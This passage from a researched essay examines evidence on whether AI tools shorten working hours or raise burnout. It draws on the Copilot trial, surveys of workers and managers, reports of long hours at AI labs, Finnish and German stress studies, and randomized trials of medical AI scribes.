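"Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The estimates in that column assume that only regular users changed their behaviour. Judging by the published figures, the trial turned about 36% of workers into regular users, so the estimate for regular users is 1.29 ÷ 0.36, or roughly 3.6 hours. If occasional users also saved some time, the true effect on regular users is smaller. The effect of getting Copilot doesn't depend on this assumption.

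Time spent on email outside normal hours fell by 18 minutes a week, with a margin of error of about seven minutes. Dillon and colleagues defined normal hours as the eight hours of the day when each person had been most active before the trial. This is the strongest evidence that an AI tool can reduce evening work, although it covers only email.

Workers with Copilot also gained 1.4 hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. The researchers call this "concentration time", but they observed only that people weren't using email. Workers could have spent some of those blocks on undisturbed lunch breaks and others prompting another AI tool over lunch.

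Workers with Copilot didn't save time by ignoring their messages. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), the companion report by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, found that they replied to as many email conversations as workers without it. They opened about 5% fewer emails, probably because Copilot summarized some for them. Recorded email time depends on when people open messages, so it may leave out some of the time they spent reading summaries.

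#### Why meetings didn't get shorter

People used Copilot most often in meetings, but meetings took as long as before. The companion report suggests that AI summaries may make meetings more useful, so people hold more of them or use them for brainstorming, which would be a rebound effect.

The main paper favours a simpler explanation. Workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but they can't shorten a meeting without their colleagues' agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. If new uses had been filling the time, the kinds of meetings people attended would probably have changed too, but they hardly did.

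The small number of users also limits what the trial can show about workload. The cycle of rising expectations that Ranganathan and Ye describe was unlikely to start in teams where only one or two people had a new email assistant. If it did start, expectations could have risen for the whole team, and comparing people with and without Copilot would not have revealed the increase.

The trial also can't show whether anyone worked fewer hours in total, since its data covered only what people did in Microsoft's software. Someone who saved an hour on email could have gone home early or spent the hour working in a database. And the 2024 version of Copilot couldn't run long tasks in the background, so people had little reason to check on it at night.

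### What workers and managers report

In surveys, people can describe their whole working day, but they have to guess how long it would have been without AI. AI users surveyed for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reported that AI cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the average reduction was 1.4%.

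Time savings varied widely around the average. About half of the users reported almost no change, while some saved more than 20% of their time. A small group worked longer with AI, which the researchers attributed to learning the tools, writing prompts and coordinating with others. An employee who finishes her old tasks faster but fills the time with new ones might report a saving even though her working day is no shorter.

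Kemp (2026) reports similar results in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, written for the polling company Gallup. Frequent AI users say they spend less time searching for information and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. If checking AI output made work much harder for most people, more of them would presumably have reported an increase.

In December, *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported on a survey in which managers said that AI had shortened their day, while most ordinary workers disagreed.

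Both groups may be right. Managers spend much of their time on email, summaries and reports, which AI handles well, and they usually have more freedom to leave when they finish. A manager may also save time at the expense of her staff, by sending them workslop. According to Cawley, bosses say that AI has become an issue in appraisals. Employees who expect their managers to judge how they use AI are unlikely to use the time it saves to go home early.

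The disagreement matters because managers set workloads. A manager who now finishes work at four may assume that AI has helped her team just as much, and give them more to do.

### Which records agree

Workdays span more time for AI users, by 48 to 90 minutes when ActivTrak compares different people and by about 40 minutes when He and colleagues follow the same people over time. A longer span doesn't necessarily mean that anyone worked more hours.

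Measures closer to actual working time mostly show small differences, in both directions. ActivTrak's AI users had 17 more productive minutes a day, the users in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* reported working 3.8% less, and hours in Danish payroll records didn't measurably change. The estimate of 3.75 extra hours from the US diaries is the exception, and it is the only one of these results for which the researchers didn't know who used AI. AI had probably not changed average working hours much by 2025, though it may have spread work over more of the day. There is less evidence about the agents of 2026.

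The effect on evening work is harder to judge, because off-hours activity rose among the developers studied by He and colleagues, while evening email fell in the Copilot trial. AI may well both reduce evening work and add to it, by removing a chore that people used to finish at night and giving them more tempting work to do instead.

None of these studies measured lost breaks. Monitoring software like ActivTrak's could provide a rough measure, because it records when activity stops and starts. A researcher could count how many employees had 30 minutes without computer activity around midday, before and after they got AI tools. This count would miss prompts sent from a private phone.

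## Rising targets and long hours at AI companies

The longest hours in the August coverage come from the technology sector, which is missing from the time diaries that Jiang and colleagues analysed. On 10 August 2026, the BBC described weeks of 70 and even 90 hours at companies that build AI. Americans work an average of 34 hours a week, down from 38 in 1950, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the BBC's interviewees described

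TechSpot's account of the BBC's report describes four people individually: a former technical employee of OpenAI, a current and a former employee of Meta, and Amin Shali, who used to work at Google. It also refers to other workers, without saying how many, but describes nobody from Anthropic individually. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

The former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks. 凤凰网 reports that this was much more than in the person's earlier jobs at other technology companies. The employee described regular crisis meetings, weekend trips to the office to catch up or check that nothing had broken, and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden dismissals.

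The same person said OpenAI never tried a four-day week in that time. Several outlets contrasted this with OpenAI's public call for other companies to test one. But the employee left in 2025 and OpenAI made its call in 2026, so the interview can't show whether the company has tried a shorter week since. TechSpot also writes that Google predicted a four-day week, but Asia Economy's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency"...But AI Developers Work* reports that the prediction came from a single engineering director.

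The weeks of more than 90 hours at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during sprints, which come before a product or feature launch and can last for weeks. Ninety hours a week is almost 13 hours a day, seven days a week, which leaves about three hours a day for meals, travel and everything else after eight hours of sleep. Someone who worked 90-hour weeks during four three-week sprints a year and 70-hour weeks in between would average about 75 hours a week over the year.

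#### "Drafted" at Meta

Meta cut about 10% of its staff in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that the cuts affected nearly 8,000 people and that the company had projected at least $125 billion in capital spending on AI for the year.

In the same year, managers moved many of Meta's employees to AI projects with little warning, which staff called being "drafted". The former employee told the BBC that people could not refuse unless they were willing to quit. Quitting must have been a hard choice during mass layoffs. Meta has since softened its approach.

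The new teams built AI tools for software engineering and other jobs, and systems for measuring how well AI models can do work people normally do. Team members often worked late and at weekends, and felt on call even when off duty. The former employee saw no end to the work, which makes sense because once a model can do one task, the team can start on the next.

#### Nights at Google

Shali, by contrast, wasn't building AI, although TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* describes him as leaving an "AI-prioritized job". He said internal engineering systems failed more often after Google shifted processors and memory storage to AI projects, and engineers often had to work through the night to fix them. He left in May and says his sleep and health have improved.

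If Shali is right about the cause, he was kept up at night because AI projects had left Google's other systems short of hardware, not because of an AI tool or a higher target. He also told the BBC that heavy use of AI tools at large companies puts too much pressure on engineers, but the outlets that retold his story give no example.

#### An outside view

Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT, told the BBC he doubts that managers will ever tell employees to rest because AI has saved them time, even at the companies that push AI hardest. He thinks people first spend the saved time setting up the tools and making sure they work. Once the tools run smoothly, 凤凰网 reports, some people take on more work because they want to achieve more, while others do so because they worry they can't otherwise prove their worth to their employer. The second motive seems especially likely at a company with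 harsh reviews and sudden dismissals.

### Long weeks before 2026

Reports of long hours at AI companies predate August 2026. A year earlier, Nolan (2025) reported in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed* that some start-ups expected staff to work "996", or 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. That is 72 hours a week, slightly more than the former OpenAI employee's minimum. Two weeks later, Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming the norm at AI start-ups and would probably continue for as long as AI was so popular.

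Researchers at the large labs gave similar accounts. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarizes a 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which many researchers compared their situation to being at war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said they were trying to fit 20 years of scientific progress into two. None of these reports is a survey of working hours, so "norm" and the 90 hours in the later headlines are both loose descriptions.

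The 2025 reports also don't show what hours were like before AI tools, because programmers were already using them by then. But the culture of long hours is older than the tools, since Chinese programmers protested against 996 in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

Some executives defend long weeks. In a leaked memo to staff, Google co-founder Sergey Brin called 60 hours a week ideal, according to the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has talked publicly about his own 90-hour weeks. Andrew Feldman, head of the AI chip maker Cerebras, finds it strange that anyone would expect to build something big on 38 hours a week. All three helped found their companies, so they probably gain much more from an extra hour of work than an ordinary employee does.

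### Competition or AI tools

The interviews don't show whether people at these companies work long hours because AI tools have raised their targets, or because they are racing competitors and would work long hours whatever tools they used.

Competition between AI labs can use up all the time that AI saves. Suppose two labs each have 100 people and need 40,000 hours of work to release a new model, which takes ten weeks if everyone works 40 hours a week. AI tools then reduce the work to 24,000 hours. One lab could keep its ten-week schedule and let everyone work 24 hours a week, but its rival would finish in six weeks at 40 hours a week, or in four at 60. If customers and investors reward whichever lab releases first, neither lab can shorten its hours without risking falling behind.

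In this example, long weeks would also have sped up releases before the labs had AI tools. A lab that worked 60 hours a week would have released its model in less than seven weeks instead of ten.

Pay may add to the pressure by making it expensive to quit. Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares, handed over in instalments across several years, and employees who leave early lose the remaining instalments. This is an inference about the companies in the BBC's report, because the published accounts of the interviews don't mention shares. PYMNTS does report that some AI researchers have become multimillionaires, and that several say they have no time to enjoy the money.

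The longest weeks come during sprints before launches, which suggests that competition matters. The former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours a week there, and between 50 and 60 outside sprints after moving to an AI start-up. AI tools got better during that time, and the start-up presumably uses them a lot. If the tools were the main cause of long hours, the person's hours would more likely have risen. This is a rough comparison based on one person, though, and the two jobs may have differed in other ways.

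Some evidence also points to rising targets. TechSpot reports that employees said AI had not reduced the amount of work their companies expected of them, and that in many cases they had to produce more. But a higher target lengthens an engineer's week only if it rises faster than her working speed does.

Competition therefore seems the better explanation for these long work weeks. Rising targets may help explain why faster tools haven't shortened them.

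### What Anthropic's code figures measure

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

TweakTown put these figures next to the BBC interviews and wrote that the gains "have also brought higher expectations". Anthropic's report doesn't make that claim, contains no figures on working hours, and states that the company doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. So the eightfold increase is not a target, unlike the doubling of output that the software company's technology chief ordered from engineers.

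The eightfold increase in merged code is also compatible with almost any change in working hours. If an engineer used to work 50 hours a week and still does, she merges eight times as much code per hour as before. If she now works 70 hours, the figure is 5.7 times, and if she works 25, it is 16 times.

Anthropic writes that the number of lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, estimates from the code figures that AI coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. This estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and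 Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

Although even a doubling of output per hour would in theory let someone do the work of a 50-hour week in 25 hours, Anthropic's report describes a lot of additional work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that sharply reduced one type of error. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without AI the company would probably not have made most of these fixes. Employees have also come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than Anthropic can pursue, like the scientists whose backlogs of untested hypotheses grew.

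Code review has also become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now checks proposed changes before engineers can merge them, which should save people some of the work. Anthropic doesn't report whether its human reviewers work longer hours than before.

### Why these companies are a poor sample

People who have left a company are freer to talk about it, but they are also more likely to have been unhappy there. A colleague who worked 45 hours a week and liked it had little reason to contact a journalist. There are also very few accounts. The detailed ones about Meta come from two people, while more than 70,000 remained at the company if the nearly 8,000 who left were about 10% of its staff.

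The companies are also unusual. Few employers have to release a better product every few months to keep up with rivals, and few employees describe their work as the most interesting scientific question in the world, as Batson did. An accountant at a building firm may use the same AI model as an engineer at OpenAI, but she isn't under the same pressure to develop new products.

These stories apply less to countries that limit working hours by law. US law sets no maximum working week for anyone aged 16 or over, while Britain and the rest of Europe generally limit it to 48 hours, including overtime. People in Sweden who read about 90-hour weeks in August are therefore unlikely to work such hours, even if their employers buy AI tools.

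The interviews are evidence against the idea that good AI tools alone will shorten the working week. People at these companies have some of the best tools in the world, yet say they still work nights and weekends. The interviews can't show whether the same tools would lengthen the week at a company that isn't racing its competitors.

### Decker and Harto

Jacobs's August article for Dagens PS gave two examples of rising demands from outside the BBC's interviews, the software developers Ky Decker in the United States and Anine Aarvold Harto in Norway.

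Jacobs wrote that Decker quit over rising productivity demands, but Decker's own explanation is broader. In April 2026, Decker published an essay, "Do I belong in tech anymore?", and described it as being about quitting, human communication and the loss of an ideal. *We're all really feeling it, huh?* (Ky, 2026), a newsletter Decker sent three days later, calls AI "just one part" of a web of social and political problems. It blames burnout on a venture capital system that demands endless growth, and doesn't mention productivity targets.

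In *The emotional aspect of burnout*, Belshaw considers AI the immediate cause of the resignation but is more interested in what Decker writes about values. Belshaw quotes Decker arguing that things worth doing take time and effort, and that people find meaning in doing them. Someone who believes this could dislike working with AI even if the targets never changed. Decker also expected to need time to recover from burnout, and had enough savings to take it.

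Many readers told Decker they felt the same. One wrote that the essay described their last ten years in tech, most of which came before AI chatbots. Decker's story is therefore better evidence of general discontent in the industry than of rising targets.

Harto, whose two-day task now takes two hours, talks more directly about targets. She doesn't say who decided she has to produce more, or whether the two hours include checking. It's also unclear how much of her work has sped up that much.

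That last point matters when a manager sets a target. Suppose a developer spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI makes eight times faster, and 32 hours on meetings, planning and other work that AI doesn't speed up. The fast tasks now take one hour, so her old workload takes 33 hours, and she can do about 21% more of everything without working overtime. If her manager has heard about the eightfold speed-up and asks for only twice as much of everything, she needs 66 hours a week.

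Managers hear many stories like Harto's. *The AI productivity paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says that some six-hour tasks now take less than an hour and that a two-week process can sometimes shrink to an afternoon, but that workers aren't getting the time back. These are best cases. In the surveys that asked AI users about their whole working week, the average time saving was 3% to 4%.

A developer can also meet a higher target within normal hours and still end the day more tired. Eliassen (2026), in *Bruker KI til alt, blir mye mer sliten enn før*, interviewed Morten Jansrud, a developer at the Norwegian company Snøkam, who lets AI do everything for him and is much more tired than before. He thinks developers will eventually have to let agents control more of the process. That might make his days easier, but people would also check less of the code, as already happened at the company that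 ordered twice the output.

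## Whether AI use raises burnout

Jansrud's tiredness alone would not count as burnout under the WHO's definition. Some studies that compare AI users with other workers find more stress among users, while others find less burnout. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers gave AI tools to randomly chosen doctors and then measured how burnt out they felt.

### How researchers measure burnout

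The best-known burnout questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. The version for people in health and social care lists 22 statements about work, and respondents mark how often each one applies, from never to every day. Nine statements concern exhaustion, five concern cynicism towards patients or clients, and eight concern a sense of accomplishment. Each group has its own score, so a nurse can be rated exhausted but not at all cynical.

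Researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn these scores into a burnout rate, and the choice can change the rate a lot. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) cites a rate of 45.2% for US physicians in 2023, which counts everyone with at least one symptom of burnout. The rate would be lower if it counted only people who were both exhausted and cynical.

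Many studies use shorter scales. The burnout part of the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index covers exhaustion and disengagement over the past two weeks. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory covers only exhaustion, with separate scores for general exhaustion, exhaustion from work and exhaustion from dealing with patients or clients. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of AI in medicine and found that none used the full Maslach inventory.

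Some studies measure burnout with a single question, such as asking workers which of five statements describes them best, from no symptoms to complete burnout. The answers correlate fairly well with exhaustion but reveal little about cynicism.

Questions that mention AI are harder to interpret. Journal of Accountancy's *Can AI actually lead to a heavier workload?* covers a survey of 1,250 US workers by the website ResumeTemplates.com, in which 37% said they had experienced "AI fatigue". Half the respondents used AI less than once a day, so some may have meant they were tired of hearing about it. The question also has no equivalent for people who don't use AI, so it can't be used to compare them with people who do.

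### Job demands and resources

*The Job Demands–Resources Model of Burnout* (2001), by the psychologists Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues, divides working conditions into demands and resources. Demands are whatever takes sustained effort, such as time pressure or difficult customers. Resources are whatever helps people do the work or cope with it, such as control over their schedule, support from colleagues and useful tools. In the model, high demands lead to exhaustion, and a lack of resources leads to disengagement. In later versions, resources also protect people from demands, so a tight deadline wears people down less if they can decide how to meet it.

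Without this protective effect, a simplified version of the model for exhaustion is

change in exhaustion = *a* × (demands added − demands removed) − *b* × (resources gained − resources lost)

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that show how much demands and resources matter. AI can change all four quantities. Suppose *a* is 1 and an AI tool fills in forms for an insurance clerk, which removes 3 points of demands. Checking the forms adds 1 point, so her exhaustion falls by 2. If her manager then raises her quota and adds another 3 points, she ends up 1 point more exhausted than before she had the tool. Losing control over the order of her work would make it worse.

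The model therefore predicts that AI can raise or lower burnout, depending on the job. This makes the model hard to refute, because it can explain almost any result afterwards. A proper test would have to measure which demands and resources changed.

Exhaustion and disengagement can also move in opposite directions. A translator who now only corrects machine translations may be less tired but care less about the job. Their burnout score on the Copenhagen inventory would improve.

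### More stress among Finnish AI users

*AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) uses survey data from Finland to compare workers who used AI with workers who didn't. It uses propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each person is to use AI from recorded characteristics such as age or occupation, then compares users with non-users who were about equally likely to use it. For example, a 30-year-old engineer who used AI might be matched with a similar engineer who didn't.

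AI users were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress, a relative increase of 25.6%, which implies a baseline of about 17%. If AI caused the difference, it would lead between four and five more people in every 100 to report stress.

The difference was concentrated among men, union members, employees who don't supervise others and people in medium-sized workplaces. The result for non-supervisors fits the demands–resources model, since they usually have less control over their work. It's less clear why men or union members would be more affected, and some differences appear by chance when researchers compare many groups.

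Dang and Huynh conclude that the stress comes from work intensification rather than fear of replacement, because AI users did more unpaid work and were more absorbed in their work but weren't more worried about losing their jobs. The unpaid work resembles the evening prompts at the Berkeley company. Absorption is more ambiguous because psychologists also count it as part of work engagement, which is usually a good sign.

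Matching removes only the differences that the survey recorded. Suppose it didn't record people's workloads before they had AI. If heavy workloads had been 15 percentage points more common among future AI users, and raised the chance of stress by 30 points, they would produce a 4.5-point gap in stress between users and non-users (0.15 × 30) even if AI had no effect. Stress could also lead people to use AI, because they can't keep up with their work.

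Another Finnish study, *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026), used nationally representative data from 2018 to 2023 and found no systematic link between how intensively people used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. The two results are compatible, because people can be stressed by a job they like. Most of the years studied also came before ChatGPT.

Neither Finnish study measured burnout. *KI skal være til hjelp, men kan gjøre oss stresset og utbrent* (Eriksen, 2026), an article on a Norwegian science site, describes a Chinese study that comes closer, though the study covers only exhaustion from AI itself. About half of its 480 participants, who all use AI daily at work, felt exhausted by constantly having to check facts or rephrase their requests. Like the "brain fry" survey, the study can't show whether these participants were more exhausted overall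 than people who do the same work without AI.

### Less stress among German workers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress*, Koch and Lodefalk (2024) combined a German survey with measures of how exposed people's work was to AI and robots. Elisson's article for Lodefalk's university, *AI reduces stress in work with multiple or new tasks*, reports that workers more strongly affected by AI were less likely to say their stress had increased. The link appeared among people who had many different tasks or had recently taken on new ones.

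The headline of Elisson's article overstates this result. If 40% of workers with little exposure say their stress has gone up, and only 30% of those with high exposure do, AI may have slowed the increase without making anyone less stressed than before.

Lodefalk told Elisson that AI may help people with many tasks by automating some and speeding up others. He had no direct explanation for the result on new tasks but suggested that they may be more stimulating. If so, task expansion would protect against stress in Germany, even though it tired people at the Berkeley company. Both are possible, since a new task can be interesting and still add too much work.

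The German data predate generative AI. Lodefalk thinks the results may still hold, but he warns that people in simple, monotonous jobs could become more stressed.

The Berlin School of Economics summarizes research on two decades of German data that found no harm from AI to mental health or job satisfaction. Employees who worked with AI were about as stressed as colleagues in less automated jobs, and some had slightly better physical health. The school attributes this to Germany's strong worker protections, training programmes and gradual adoption of technology. This explanation is plausible, but a study of one country can't test it.

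### UKG's survey of frontline workers

UKG, which sells software for managing staff and pay, surveyed 8,200 frontline workers in ten countries. These are people who have to do their jobs in person, such as nurses, shop assistants and factory workers. According to *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (Davison, 2026), 41% of those who used AI reported burnout, compared with 54% of those who didn't.

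The article also gives an overall burnout rate of 76%, which can't refer to the same thing as the two group rates. If every respondent belongs to one of the two groups, the overall rate has to lie between 41% and 54%. With slightly more than a third of workers using AI, it should be roughly 50%. The 76% most likely includes people who feel burnt out only occasionally.

Differences between countries could explain much of the gap. In India 84% of frontline workers used AI, compared with 28% in the United States. Suppose UKG had surveyed 1,000 workers in each of two countries with these levels of AI use, and that 40% of workers in the first country and 55% in the second were burnt out, whether or not they used AI. In the combined sample, 44% of AI users would be burnt out, compared with 52% of non-users, so AI would appear to reduce burnout even though it had no effect. These burnout rates are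 invented, but UKG could easily check for this by comparing users and non-users within each country.

### Trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor then checks and signs. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which US physicians spent about half of their office day on electronic records and desk work and about a quarter with patients. Hospitals hoped that AI scribes would reduce burnout, so researchers measured it.

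#### Two scribes compared with none

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to three groups for two months. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a medical tool distinct from the office software in the Copilot trial. Another got a scribe called Nabla, and the third worked as usual. The table shows how each AI group changed relative to the doctors without a scribe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

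| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |

Doctors with the DAX scribe felt less exhausted, although they used it in only a third of their visits and saved hardly any time on notes. Their scores improved by 0.32 points on the Stanford index's exhaustion scale, a modest change equal to 8% of the full range.

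The trial's main outcome was time spent on notes, and Lukac and colleagues write that larger trials need to confirm the results on burnout. The doctors also knew which group they were in, so those who had hoped for a scribe may have rated the past two weeks better if they got one, or been disappointed if they didn't. Randomization doesn't remove this problem, which affects questionnaire answers more than recorded minutes.

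The scribes also made mistakes. On average, doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they still had to check every note.

#### The Wisconsin trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial that had burnout as a main outcome. It included 66 practitioners, mostly physicians, at the University of Wisconsin's health system. They were randomly assigned to three waves, which started using an AI scribe made by Abridge at different times. Everyone eventually got the scribe, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Abridge did not fund the trial.

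The burnout score combined exhaustion and disengagement on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Gong and colleagues, the scribe lowered it by 0.44 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), or 11% of the scale's range.

Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. These percentages match 37 of 66 people and 23 of 65, so they probably compare almost the whole group before and after. The 0.44-point result is better evidence because it uses the random order. The drop in percentages looks larger partly because a small change in score can move someone across the cut-off.

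The practitioners spent about 20 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, but the drop was not statistically significant once the researchers excluded extreme values.

The other main outcome, professional fulfilment, hardly changed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a non-significant increase of 0.14 points. So the scribe seems to have made the work less draining without making it much more rewarding, as one would expect from a tool that takes over a chore.

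#### Two scribes compared with each other

In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two AI scribes, one after the other, in random order. Both lowered general and work-related exhaustion on the Copenhagen inventory by similar amounts. One saved about three more minutes a day on notes than the other. Neither made much difference to evening work on patient records.

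Because everyone used a scribe, randomizing the order shows only whether one tool is better than the other. The claim that both reduce burnout depends on comparing people's burnout before and after they started using the tools, as in the studies without randomization.

#### Before-and-after studies

The largest effects come from studies with no comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The burnout rate, measured with a single question, fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

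Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports an even larger fall in burnout, of 21.2 percentage points, at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The study surveyed more than 1,400 clinicians there and at another health system, but Gong and colleagues write that the 21.2-point figure comes from 265 clinicians at Mass General Brigham who completed surveys both before and after. They also report the result at 42 days, while the Gazette reports it at 84. People who had stopped using the scribe had less reason to fill in a second survey about it.

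Burnout among US physicians was already falling, from 62.8% in 2021 to 45.2% in 2023 according to Sucharitrak, but a decline of less than one point a month is far too slow to explain a 13-point drop in 30 days. The timing of enrolment may matter more, because doctors are more likely to volunteer for a scribe during an especially bad month, and many would feel better a month later anyway.

Not every study of this kind found an improvement. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at one medical group, found no significant change in burnout among participants, although frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Most participants believed they were saving hours of record-keeping outside clinic time each week, but frequent users' recorded saving on notes comes to 68 minutes over five days.

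#### The combined results

Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies with 502 participants and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half with a scribe, with a confidence interval from a 75% fall to a 14% fall. Their prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new but similar clinic, runs from a 94% fall to odds almost four times as high, so the combined results can't rule out harm at the next clinic. A prediction interval based on only three studies is nearly always this wide.

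Gong and colleagues combined the trials by Lukac and Afshar with a third study and found that exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points. The third study tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, according to their own list of studies, although they present the result as one about scribes. They rate the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low, partly because the literature is small, mostly covers two commercial products, and may be missing studies that found no benefit. They also caution that the participants were volunteers who adopted AI early.

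#### Relief without much saved time

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who hadn't, at five US medical centres. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes but only 13.4 fewer minutes on patient records as a whole, which suggests that a little of the time went into other work on the records. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers, who say this work may have included patients' messages, test results and checking notes for accuracy.

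Adopters also saw about one more patient every two weeks, an increase of 1.7%, which is a small rebound effect. Their record-keeping outside working hours did not change significantly.

Senior author Rebecca Mishuris says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such small time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. The trials support this, since DAX lowered exhaustion without saving measurable time. Sucharitrak reports the same result for the tool that drafts replies to patients.

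The relief may come from having to pay attention to fewer things at once. A doctor without a scribe listens to the patient while typing, or keeps the details in mind until she can write them down. By late afternoon, she may have six unfinished notes, each of which could still be taking up some of her attention. A scribe drafts each note straight away. She may then spend as long checking notes as she used to spend writing them, but she has less to remember. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten participants described better focus on their patients and less mental effort, which fits this explanation. They may also have answered this way because they expected to feel better.

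### Why the results differ

*Auswirkungen von Künstlicher Intelligenz auf psychische Belastung in der Arbeitswelt* (Langer and Kluge, 2026) is a research review for the VBG, a German insurer for workplace accidents. Langer and Kluge conclude that AI can help and strain workers at the same time, and that which effect is stronger depends largely on how the AI is designed and introduced. The risks they list include unrealistic expectations, more intense work, loss of control and worries about jobs. AI skills and enough time for training help.

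The Wisconsin trial met several of the good conditions. Participants had to be willing to use the scribe and had to complete training before they started. The scribe also had one clear purpose. The Finnish workers in Dang and Huynh's study, by contrast, used AI in all kinds of jobs, probably with very different amounts of training.

#### Tasks that AI removes or adds

Medicine offers the best test of whether AI's effect on workload depends on what the AI does, because studies of different tools used the same workload questionnaire with people in similar jobs. AI scribes mostly lowered perceived workload. But Gong and colleagues report that workload rose from 43 to 57 points out of 100 when a children's emergency department introduced AI that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The warnings gave staff something new to respond to without removing any existing work. In a German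 radiology department, AI that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans didn't reduce workload, and average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes.

Even an AI scribe can add work if it replaces a human one. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes on the notes for an adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one, apparently because the human left them less to correct.

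These studies are small and differ in other ways, so they can't settle the question. But they fit the "brain fry" survey, in which people who handed repetitive tasks to AI were less burnt out and people who had to supervise AI closely were more tired. They also fit the Finnish result, because unpaid work is an added demand. This explanation has the most support of the possible ones.

Relieving doctors could still mean more work for other staff. Sucharitrak argues that AI tends to shift work from writing to checking, and potentially from doctors to nurses and assistants, rather than remove it. The scribe trials would have missed any work that moved to other staff, because they measured only the people who used the tool.

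#### Control over the pace of work

Doctors in the trials could choose when to use the scribe, and many used it in fewer than half of their visits. They had less control over their schedules, which may have protected them. Patients set the pace, as they do for the hospital receptionist, so a doctor who finishes her notes early has few extra tasks to start and keeps most of the relief.

Loss of control over decisions may be more harmful. In *Does AI at Work Increase Stress?*, Klonek and Parker (2025) propose that people lose autonomy when AI takes control of decisions. A warehouse worker whose next task comes from an algorithm has less control than a doctor who can delete an AI-written draft. In UKG's survey, a third of frontline workers said they would quit if they had to use AI in ways that made no sense.

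Control alone doesn't prevent strain. Employees at the Berkeley company could choose whether to use AI and what to use it for, but that freedom made it easier to take on too much, and some felt stretched.

#### Fear of losing one's job

Fear of replacement can't explain the Finnish result, because AI users there were no more worried about their jobs than similar non-users. This fear may matter more in countries with weaker protections. In UKG's survey, two in three workers worried that AI might replace them, and almost half were trying to prove their worth, for example by working longer hours or coming in when ill. Such pressure would raise burnout among people who have never used AI, which could make AI users look better off by comparison.

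Doctors have less reason to worry that an AI scribe will replace them than do the people who used to write their notes. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of Wisconsin clinicians using virtual scribes, people who usually work remotely, has fallen from 250 to 35 since the health system adopted AI. The trial did not measure burnout among the scribes.

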